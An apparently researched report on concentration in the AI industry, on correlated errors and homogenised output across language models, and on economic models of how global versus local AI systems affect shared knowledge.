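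Website visits leave out phone apps, which show a similar pattern. In June 2026, the analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of the assistant market below 50% for the first time (Mehta, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time*). ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude still accounted for 89% of the time people spent in assistant apps (Tech Newsday, *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*). Sensor Tower also found users very willing to switch, which Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) attributes to habits that aren't yet fixed. Those habits may become fixed as assistants start to act on people's behalf. PPC Land reports that France's competition authority warned in July 2026 that such agents could concentrate the digital economy around a few firms unless regulators act on data access, interoperability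 and default settings.

### Why capacity gathers in a few companies

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, that is $100 per user for 10 million users but $1 per user for a billion. The company with more users can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. It also sees more of what people ask and where the answers fail, which it can use to improve its models. However, cep finds that concerns about data have grown only moderately, partly because developers can now train on text generated by other models.

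Chips are scarce because they take years to design and make, so supply responds slowly to demand. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The OECD fears that chip makers will favour their largest customers during shortages. It also lists specialised skills as a scarce input, and a shortage of researchers favours whoever can pay them most.

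Almost nobody can afford the sums involved. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the OECD. West (2026) testified to the US Senate in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year.

Start-ups can get compute by giving up part of their independence. A January 2025 report by US Federal Trade Commission staff, summarised by Tech Policy Press, covers deals in which cloud companies take equity in model developers that buy their services. Such deals tie the most promising developers to firms they might otherwise displace, so the number of rival developers overstates competition at the model layer.

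### What works against concentration

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. Lower prices have let many more people and small firms use capable models. But a task can still become more expensive if it takes more tokens. After an 80% price cut, an AI agent that uses ten times as many tokens for a task as a chatbot would cost twice as much to run as the chatbot did before the cut.

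Better algorithms also weaken the advantage of size, because they let a developer get the same performance from less compute. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of recent progress comes from better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which measures how well a model can compress the information in text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Loss has fallen at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the decline alone doesn't show how much is due to better algorithms and how much to more compute. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that AI developers rarely share even this much.

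If a capable model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had in late 2025 could complete the training run in about two and a half days. A newcomer renting 50,000 H100-equivalents could finish in about two months. On these rough assumptions, many companies could carry out the final training run, provided they know what to run.

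Discovering a better algorithm takes much more compute than copying one, because researchers have to try many ideas and each trial uses compute. Epoch estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and half to serving users. It estimates that research and training took a larger share in 2024, and that most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If an algorithm leaks or is rediscovered, a rival can use it without repeating all the failed experiments. But a company that keeps its methods secret can turn a lead in compute into a lead in algorithms, so algorithmic progress helps challengers only to the extent that the ideas spread.

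More compute hasn't guaranteed more customers. Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but, according to Menlo's figures, a considerably larger share of the business market. Open-weight models also put pressure on prices, because they trail the best closed models by only a few months.

### Four ways the market could develop

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026), a senior fellow at Mozilla, argues that the structure of the AI market is not settled and will depend on how much capital it takes to build a competitive model and how far models become commodities that buyers treat as interchangeable. Gahntz combines these two factors into four scenarios. The table pairs each scenario with present facts that fit it.

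| | Low cost of entry | High cost of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | Generic AI: many companies make cheap, capable models, much as they make drugs whose patents have expired. Fits: 47 developers, and prices down nearly 80%. | Brent Crude AI: models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only giants can afford to produce them. Fits: users who switch readily, and about $700 billion of capital spending by four companies. |
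| Models are not interchangeable | Specialized Frontiers: companies with rare data or close ties to an industry lead in separate fields. Fits: Harvey, an AI service for law that had 100,000 lawyers as users in March 2026. | Big AI: each generation needs more compute, data and money than the last. Fits: three providers with most business use, and a 17-fold rise in OpenAI's compute in two years. |

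The evidence for the right-hand column is currently stronger. Training a known design may be fairly cheap, but doing research and serving a billion users are not. Harvey is weak evidence for Specialized Frontiers because it sells an application, which can succeed while running on another company's general-purpose model.

Whether models are becoming interchangeable is harder to judge. Consumers switch easily between models and the leaders change often, which suggests that models are becoming interchangeable. But businesses that could buy from dozens of developers mostly choose three, so they must see some difference in quality, reliability or convenience. Gahntz observes that only Big AI (the lower right-hand cell) would justify the current valuations of the leading AI developers, so investors are in effect betting on that outcome.

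Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four scenarios. Even the Generic AI scenario, the most favourable for independent application developers, would run on a few companies' data centres. Having a range of model makers would give users varied answers and some choice of provider, but the data centre owners would keep their power over everyone who rents from them.

### What a crash could do

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that if investors are wrong, a crash could increase the concentration that their money paid for. Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

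The railways are a worrying precedent for AI. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how the American railway industry consolidated after the financial panic of 1873. J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

Something similar could happen in AI. West cites Morgan Stanley's projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. If lenders lost confidence, developers that rent their compute and depend on new investment would run short of money first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other profitable businesses, and the AI Now Institute argues that their wealth lets them bear losses that would ruin others. They could buy a failing tenant's models, staff and customers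 at a low price. Model development, now the most competitive layer of the industry, would then be left to divisions of the companies that own the data centres.

The analogy is imperfect because chips go out of date within years, while track lasts for decades, and customers can reach any AI provider over the internet, while a town often had only one line. The giants are also spending the most, so a crash could leave them with heavy losses and excess chips that newcomers could rent cheaply. Princeton CITP suggests that, with supportive regulation, open-weight models might survive a bust and be useful for others to build on. The outcome would depend largely on whether competition authorities blocked the takeovers, which is harder when the company being bought would otherwise go bankrupt.

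## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Suppose some of the 101 people from the jury example, who are each right 60% of the time, start copying an AI model that is right 80% of the time. This makes each copier more accurate but the majority vote less accurate.

| People who copy the model | Average accuracy of an individual | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
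| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

This happens because the copiers vote as a block. The majority needs 51 correct votes. With 30 copiers, if the model is right, the other 71 people need to supply only 21 correct votes, which they practically always do. If the model is wrong, 51 of those 71 people must be right, which happens about 3% of the time. The majority's accuracy is therefore

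$$0.8\times 1.00+0.2\times 0.03\approx 0.81$$

Without copying, the group was already right 98% of the time, so the model's correct answers could add very little. When the model is wrong, the people who copy it now cause the group to lose votes it would usually have gotten right. Once 51 people copy the model, they outvote everyone else, and the group is right exactly as often as the model. If the model were more accurate than the group, say right 99% of the time, everyone could copy it and the majority would be right more often.

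Competition between providers could also help. If the 30 copiers split evenly among three models that are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority's accuracy rises back to 96%. If the three models always make the same mistakes, it stays at 81%.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a similar loss can occur without any vote. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can use its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm, which gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

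Suppose one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

If both firms use their own recruiters, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it hires someone else, the second firm prefers her to the remaining applicant 70% of the time (whenever it ranked her first, and half the times it ranked her second). The chance that one of the firms hires her is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. If both use the algorithm, the second firm no longer takes a fresh look at the applicants the first passed over. The firms hire the algorithm's top two choices, which include her only 85% of the time.

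Each firm nevertheless has a reason to adopt the algorithm. The table gives a firm's own chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it and each ends up with 42.5% instead of 44%.

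Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because better applicants are then left. The theorem doesn't cover every more accurate algorithm. For example, if an algorithm ranked the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, one of the firms would hire her 90% of the time, more often than if they used the recruiters.

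Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that firms can limit the damage by seeking out information that their rivals lack. It cites a proof that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of the people hired is always at least half of the best possible total, and is usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

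A shared algorithm could also combine many independent assessments. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. They did almost as well when each firm used its own estimates, and worst when they all used a single ordinary algorithm. However, someone would first have to gather all the information needed for the average, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt is practical.

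Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture discourages exploration. Suppose a hiring platform ranks people by how recruiters have responded to them so far. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate, she drops down the list, fewer people see her, and the platform never gets the data that would correct her ranking. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people who choose in turn between two options and always pick the one with the better record. The group failed to identify the better option more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own.

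### Rejected by every employer

Monoculture could also harm particular people. If every employer uses the same screening software and it underrates someone, applying elsewhere won't help her.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how far using different models would prevent applicants from being rejected by every firm. They had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair rejections.

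Hedden and Raghavan answer that software does not change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people remain without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though monoculture may change which ten. Once a firm hires the applicant that every firm ranks first, the next firm may make its offer to its second choice.

Kim and colleagues' second simulation, in which each firm fills exactly one job, supports part of this reply. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the few applicants that model favoured received many offers and could choose among them. Sharing one model also reduced the advantage of people who could apply widely. The firms did worst with a single shared model and best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection but also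 more accurate.

The reply fits jobs better than loans or diagnoses. A bank that rejects a good borrower does not have to lend to someone else instead, and missing one patient's disease does not help another patient get a correct diagnosis. In lending and diagnosis, shared errors can therefore increase the total number of people harmed.

### How often models err together

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

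Agreement was about two percentage points higher on Helm, and seven on Hugging Face, when two models came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers appeal to almost anyone. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Either way, the errors don't cancel out when the models' answers are combined into a group judgement.

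Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent voters. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, so nine models were worth

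$$\frac{9}{1+(9-1)\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same data is 5.8, so people share errors too, but fewer of them. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same abilities would have reached about 94%, and the best single model managed 71.8% alone. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

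Newer models also make the same mistakes. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models err together predicted that all 67 would fail only 2.1% of the problems. Voting could not have produced a correct answer to those 17 problems because none of the models answered them correctly.

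A few of the 17 may have faulty answer keys. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, and an audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions barely changed the errors that the models shared, so faulty keys were not the main cause of the shared errors in that study.

Switching to another company's model helps only a little. Among 15 models that Chen tested on a mixture of subjects, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.46 between families. On a harder set of questions the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger drop can make little difference. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their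 errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues, who read models' verdicts from their internal activity, found that the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. Shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but rose slightly when they used a second way of reading the verdicts. Someone who wants one model to check another should therefore look first for an accurate checker, and second for one from a different company.

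Choosing models by their behaviour works better than choosing them by brand. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers by the patterns in their text, then built panels of five dissimilar models. By majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable panels. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because the available models differ so little.

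### Questions without a right answer

Similarity between models also matters on open-ended questions, where there are no errors to cancel out, because people who all receive the same suggestion may stop considering others.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots, collecting 50 answers per model to each request. It measured how similar the answers were using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts score 1. For 79% of requests, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

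Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores have no proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. This does not explain all of it, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

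In the re-test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models still described time as a river, compared with 90.2% in the part of the original data that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reflecting human habits. Testing this would require giving people the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale but discarded the results because they suspected that most of the answers came from AI.

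Research on other creative tasks does compare models with people. Kim and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each one by GPT-4. Attempts to vary the model's output did not remove the gap.

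### Writing and brainstorming with AI

Experiments suggest that similar AI outputs often lead to similar human work, even though people can ignore AI's suggestions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but also more like one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes an experiment which found that ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but that the group's ideas overlapped more because the model gave different people similar suggestions.

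As in the copying example, each person gains but the group loses something. A novelist who wants one good plot may reasonably accept that trade-off, but a research funder who wants many different approaches to a problem has more reason to worry.

Whether AI makes people's writing more alike depends on what they ask it to do. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance, in which people wrote metaphors. Writers who received ideas from AI produced a more uniform collection than people writing alone, but those who used AI only to polish the wording of their own ideas kept their variety. The experiment covered one short creative task, but it suggests that people can preserve variety by thinking of their own ideas before consulting a model.

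### When a shared model improves group judgement

The copying example assumes that each person is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, having 30 of the 101 people copy a model that is right 80% of the time raises the majority's accuracy from 2% to 78%. A model therefore helps most on questions that most people get wrong and the model usually gets right.

People do share errors. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. They add that bias in a single algorithm may be easier to find and remove than bias spread across many different ones.

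Models learn from human writing, however, and may pick up human biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. Across five subject areas, the models' biases correlated at 0.87 with those of people forecasting before ChatGPT's release. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the models having inherited human errors.

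The three models' forecasting errors also had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. This overstates how alike the models are, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster's predictions less accurate at once. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the human forecasts, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

Users can also ask for more variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request. One told the model to guess what most models would write and then do something different. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea, down from 48%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues would prefer developers to train models for variety so that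 users don't have to ask for it, but they did not test such training.

Incentives alone may not be enough to make AI agents that act on people's behalf choose differently from one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which models kept making similar choices in a game that paid them to differ, while human players in the same position varied their choices.

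AI can also help a group use the variety of views it already has. A model can read thousands of comments on a planning proposal, sort them into positions and pick out an objection that only three people raised. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues trained a model to draft group statements from people's individual opinions and revise them after criticism. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards. This can help people reach a compromise, but agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, as the Zurich estimation experiment showed.

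A summary can also misrepresent the disagreement it describes. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that models' ratings matched human ratings less closely when people disagreed about an answer. A model may therefore be least reliable on contested questions, where a group most needs a mediator. Letting participants correct the draft, as Tessler and colleagues did, is a sensible safeguard.

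### Do open-weight models err differently?

None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing a model's weights, but they give little reason to expect open-weight models to be more varied in their mistakes. The Hugging Face models, which are open-weight, gave the same wrong answers at a rate well above chance, as did the mix of open and closed models on Helm. The two percentages are hard to compare because the questions had different numbers of options. Measured as a share of the distance between chance and complete agreement, they come to 34% for Hugging Face and 40% for Helm. The difference is small, and the two sets of models also differed in accuracy.

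Open and closed models can also resemble each other closely. In Jiang and colleagues' data, responses from the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, near the top of the range for pairs of different models. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Shared training data is one likely cause, since most developers draw on the same public internet. Another is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which may pass on mistakes along with abilities. Tieman and Markou suggest both, and Jiang and colleagues raise similar possibilities, but neither team could test them because most developers keep their training data secret.

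Open weights can make AI models' mistakes more similar. Anyone can adapt a popular open model, so hundreds of companies may offer products derived from it. A buyer who compares ten of these products may in effect be consulting one model. Among models on Hugging Face, pairs with the same basic architecture agreed on their wrong answers about eight percentage points more often than other pairs.

Anyone who owns a copy of a model can change it. A hospital could retrain an open-weight model on its own patients' records, and a newspaper could train one on an archive that no other developer has. Customers of a closed model can retrain it only as far as its provider allows. Whether the retrained models would make different mistakes depends on how much new information their owners add, because light retraining leaves most of what the original model learned in place.

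## Is one global AI worse for shared knowledge than many local ones?

In the copying example, 30 people took answers from a model that learned nothing from them. Real models train on what people write, which now includes what they write after consulting a model. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* and prove that an AI trained on a whole population's beliefs can leave that population further from the truth than it would be without AI. In their mathematical model, AIs trained on better-informed local groups always help.

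### How beliefs spread without AI

The analysis builds on DeGroot learning, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate of some quantity. In every round, they replace it with a weighted average of estimates from the people they listen to, usually including themselves. The weights stay fixed, and no new evidence arrives.

Suppose a town wants to know how many days a year its river is unsafe for swimming. Two groups of residents, 60% and 40% of the town, start with average estimates of 10 and 20 days. Every resident's estimate is equally reliable, so the best answer is the plain average, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 days. Members of the larger group give weight 0.9 to their own group and 0.1 to the other. Members of the smaller group give 0.7 to their own and 0.3 to the larger one.

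After one round the groups' averages are 11 and 17, after two they are 11.6 and 15.2, and eventually both settle at 12.5. The larger group's information gets a weight of 0.75 instead of the efficient 0.60, because the smaller group listens to the larger one three times as much as the larger one listens to it. The learning gap is the distance between the final belief and the best answer, here 1.5 days.

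### Adding an AI that learns from its users

Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI that everyone can consult. Three quantities describe it:

- The training weights are the shares that different people's beliefs have in its training data (they are unrelated to the learned weights inside a model). Here α is the larger group's share.
- Reliance, β, is the weight a person gives to the AI's answer. The remaining 1 − β goes to the people they already listened to.
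- Persistence, ρ, is the share of its previous answer that the AI keeps in each round. A low ρ means fast retraining.

If $a_t$ is the AI's answer in round $t$, $m_t$ the average belief in its training data, $p_t$ a person's belief and $q_t$ the average belief of those they listen to, then

$$a_{t+1}=\rho\,a_t+(1-\rho)\,m_t \quad\text{and}\quad p_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,q_t+\beta\,a_t$$

The AI's first answer uses the estimates people made before they talked to one another. Under mild conditions, everyone then converges on a single belief, and Theorem 1 gives a formula for that belief in any network. The table applies the formula to the town, with β = 0.5 for everyone.

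| Training data | Retraining | Larger group's final weight | Final belief (best: 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.75 | 12.5 days |
| Larger group over-represented (α = 0.8) | Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 0.78 | 12.2 days |
| Larger group over-represented (α = 0.8) | Slow (ρ = 0.9) | 0.80 | 12.0 days |
| Proportional (α = 0.6) | Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 0.66 | 13.4 days |
| Proportional (α = 0.6) | Slow (ρ = 0.9) | 0.61 | 13.9 days |

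For this town the formula reduces to

$$\text{final weight}=0.75+k\,(\alpha-0.75)$$

where *k* is about 0.63 with fast retraining and 0.90 with slow. The result always lies between the weight that conversation alone would produce and the larger group's share of the training data. Slow retraining moves it closer to the training share, which helps when the data are proportional and does harm when they are badly skewed.

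Speed matters because of that first answer. A slow AI keeps a record of what people thought before they influenced one another, while a fast one soon reflects beliefs that conversation has already skewed. Being slow helps only if such a record exists. If the AI arrived after the town had settled on 12.5 days, every belief in its data would be 12.5, and no choice of weights or speed could recover the 14. Current models learned from people who had already been talking to one another for years.

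### Training data that help in every setting

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that a developer who knew the network and how much everyone relied on the AI could always find training weights that improve on having no AI, even with fast retraining. In the town, any α between about 0.28 and 0.75 would achieve this.

That range depends on how much each group relies on the AI. Suppose the larger group barely uses it (β = 0.05) and the smaller group relies on it almost completely (β = 0.95). The range becomes 0.14 to 0.56, so even proportional data are harmful, raising the larger group's final weight to 0.77. If the two β values are swapped, the range is 0.34 to 0.83. A developer who can't tell which of these three patterns holds has to choose a share between 0.34 and 0.56 to stay within all three ranges.

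The paper's main theorem extends this uncertainty to many more settings. It uses a network of two groups, in which the larger is π times the size of the smaller and people are *h* times as likely to have a link to a member of their own group as to an outsider. A training weight *robustly* improves learning if it reduces the learning gap for every *h* in a given range and for every pair of reliance levels between 0 and 1. Provided the range of *h* starts above 2π and extends beyond 20π, there is a threshold ρ\* such that

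- if ρ is below ρ\*, the training weights that robustly improve learning have measure zero, so essentially none qualify;
- if ρ is above ρ\*, a whole interval of them qualifies.

The proof shows that ρ\* is at least one half, but it can be much higher. For a 60–40 population with *h* ranging from 3.1 to 31, the paper's formulas give a value of about 0.98, so the AI could move only about 2% of the way towards current beliefs in each round. Even the "slow" AI in the table would be too fast. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so the threshold can't be converted into months between training runs.

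"Robustly" is a very demanding standard, since a training weight fails if it does slight harm in one setting, even if it helps in nearly all the others. The settings include a town where people are 30 times as likely to have a link within their group as outside it, and one where half the population ignores the AI while the other half relies almost entirely on it. Acemoglu and colleagues chose the bounds on *h* to simplify the proof and say they aren't necessary. Because the standard is so strict, the theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee a fast-retraining AI will help, not that such an AI usually does harm.

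When both groups rely on the AI equally, it always widens the learning gap if the larger group's share of the training data exceeds π²/(π² + 1), where π is the ratio of the larger group's size to the smaller's. For a 60% majority, that threshold is 69%. More segregation widens the gap further. Giving the minority more than half the training weight isn't a safe correction either. If that reliance is low, it helps only at moderate levels of segregation. In a well-mixed population it over-corrects, and in a highly segregated one the groups talk too little to keep the AI's answer in check.

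### One AI for every topic, or one for each

Acemoglu and colleagues compare global and local AI using two topics. Each group has first-hand information about one topic, as fishermen might about fish stocks and nurses about hospital waiting times. The other group starts with a belief of zero about that topic. Each local AI trains only on the informed group's beliefs about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. The paper's local AI can also represent a local newspaper or a professional association.

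Under these assumptions, local AIs bring people closer to the truth on both topics than no AI would, at any retraining speed. By Theorem 3, if a single global AI replaces them, people learn less about at least one topic than they did with the local AIs. The global AI uses the same training weights for both topics but gives a separate answer for each.

Suppose retraining is fast in the town's network, and each group gives weight 0.5 to the AI for its own topic and 0.3 to the other AI. The global AI uses proportional data, and everyone gives it weight 0.5. The table shows the final weight on the informed group's knowledge, which would ideally be 1.

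| Topic | No AI | Two local AIs | One global AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the larger group | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Known to the smaller group | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

If the global AI leads to a final weight *w* for the larger group, beliefs miss the truth by 1 − *w* on one topic and by *w* on the other, so the two errors always add up to 1. With local AIs, they add up to less than 1 (here 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42), so the global AI can't match them on both topics. Training it only on the larger group would reduce the first error to 0.09, slightly better than the local AI's 0.10, but raise the second to 0.91.

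### How much of this applies to real AI

The global AI does worse than the local ones partly because the theoretical model assumes that it can't learn that fishermen know more about fish and nurses more about hospitals, and that it treats "I have no idea" as a belief of zero. A general-purpose AI that could identify who knows what would give each group more weight on its own subject and do as well as the local AIs. Theorem 3 is therefore a result about uniform weighting. It still describes a real risk, because some groups write far more online than others, and the volume of text on a subject is a poor guide to expertise.

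The argument doesn't depend on who owns the AI either. One company could run a thousand variants of its model, each trained on a different community's knowledge, and get the benefits of local AI while controlling them all. If ten competing companies each trained a model on the same web pages and served everybody, those models would be ten global AIs. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the case of several global AIs with different training weights to future research. Even an AI that a community runs itself is local in this sense only if it learns something from that community.

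The model's most important omission is new evidence. Real AI systems also learn from experiments, software tools that check their answers, and data that developers select for quality. If the town's AI took just 1% of each update from accurate measurements of the river, everyone would eventually reach the true figure, whatever the training weights. With β = 0.5, the remaining error would halve about every 215 rounds with the fast AI and about every 830 with the slow one, an advantage of fast retraining that the original model leaves out. But if the 1% came from a provider's mistaken opinion, everyone would eventually adopt that opinion at the same rate, regardless of what they knew at the start.

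Local AI can also entrench local mistakes. In the model, the informed group's errors are independent and average out to zero, but fishermen protecting their livelihoods may all overestimate the stocks. In the example, 90% of their shared error would end up in everyone's beliefs with local AI, compared with 75% without AI and 66% with global AI. Local AI is therefore a good choice when a group has better information than outsiders, but not when it mainly has a shared interest or prejudice, which local AI would reinforce.

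People in the model also never change how much they rely on the AI, even if its answers are poor. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* lets people seek other sources when they think it worthwhile. In its default simulation, making AI-generated content 20% cheaper than traditional sources still left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, studies a different danger, that people learn less because AI advises them. In that model, better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare. The harm from pooling therefore depends on the feedback loop.

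DeGroot learning has had few real-world tests, according to *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026). In that paper's experiments, the final beliefs of networked language models depended very little on their initial beliefs, contrary to DeGroot's prediction. If people behaved like that, neither the town's original estimates nor the training weights would matter much.

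### When fresh evidence isn't enough

New evidence corrects errors only if people remain willing to learn from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) shows that people can settle on a false belief even when they receive a new measurement in every round. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own view, so they count that view twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and new measurements affect their beliefs less and less.

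If *n* users each give the AI's stated confidence a fraction λ₂ of its face value, and the AI does the same to theirs with a fraction λ₁, the population settles on a false belief whenever

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 users, both fractions need only exceed 0.1. If ten local AIs served ten users each, both would have to exceed about 0.32, so smaller groups are safer at any given level of trust. But people may trust a small, familiar source more. Qiu and colleagues note that five friends can influence someone more than a poll of five million people, and warn that a personalised AI only gives each user a smaller echo chamber.

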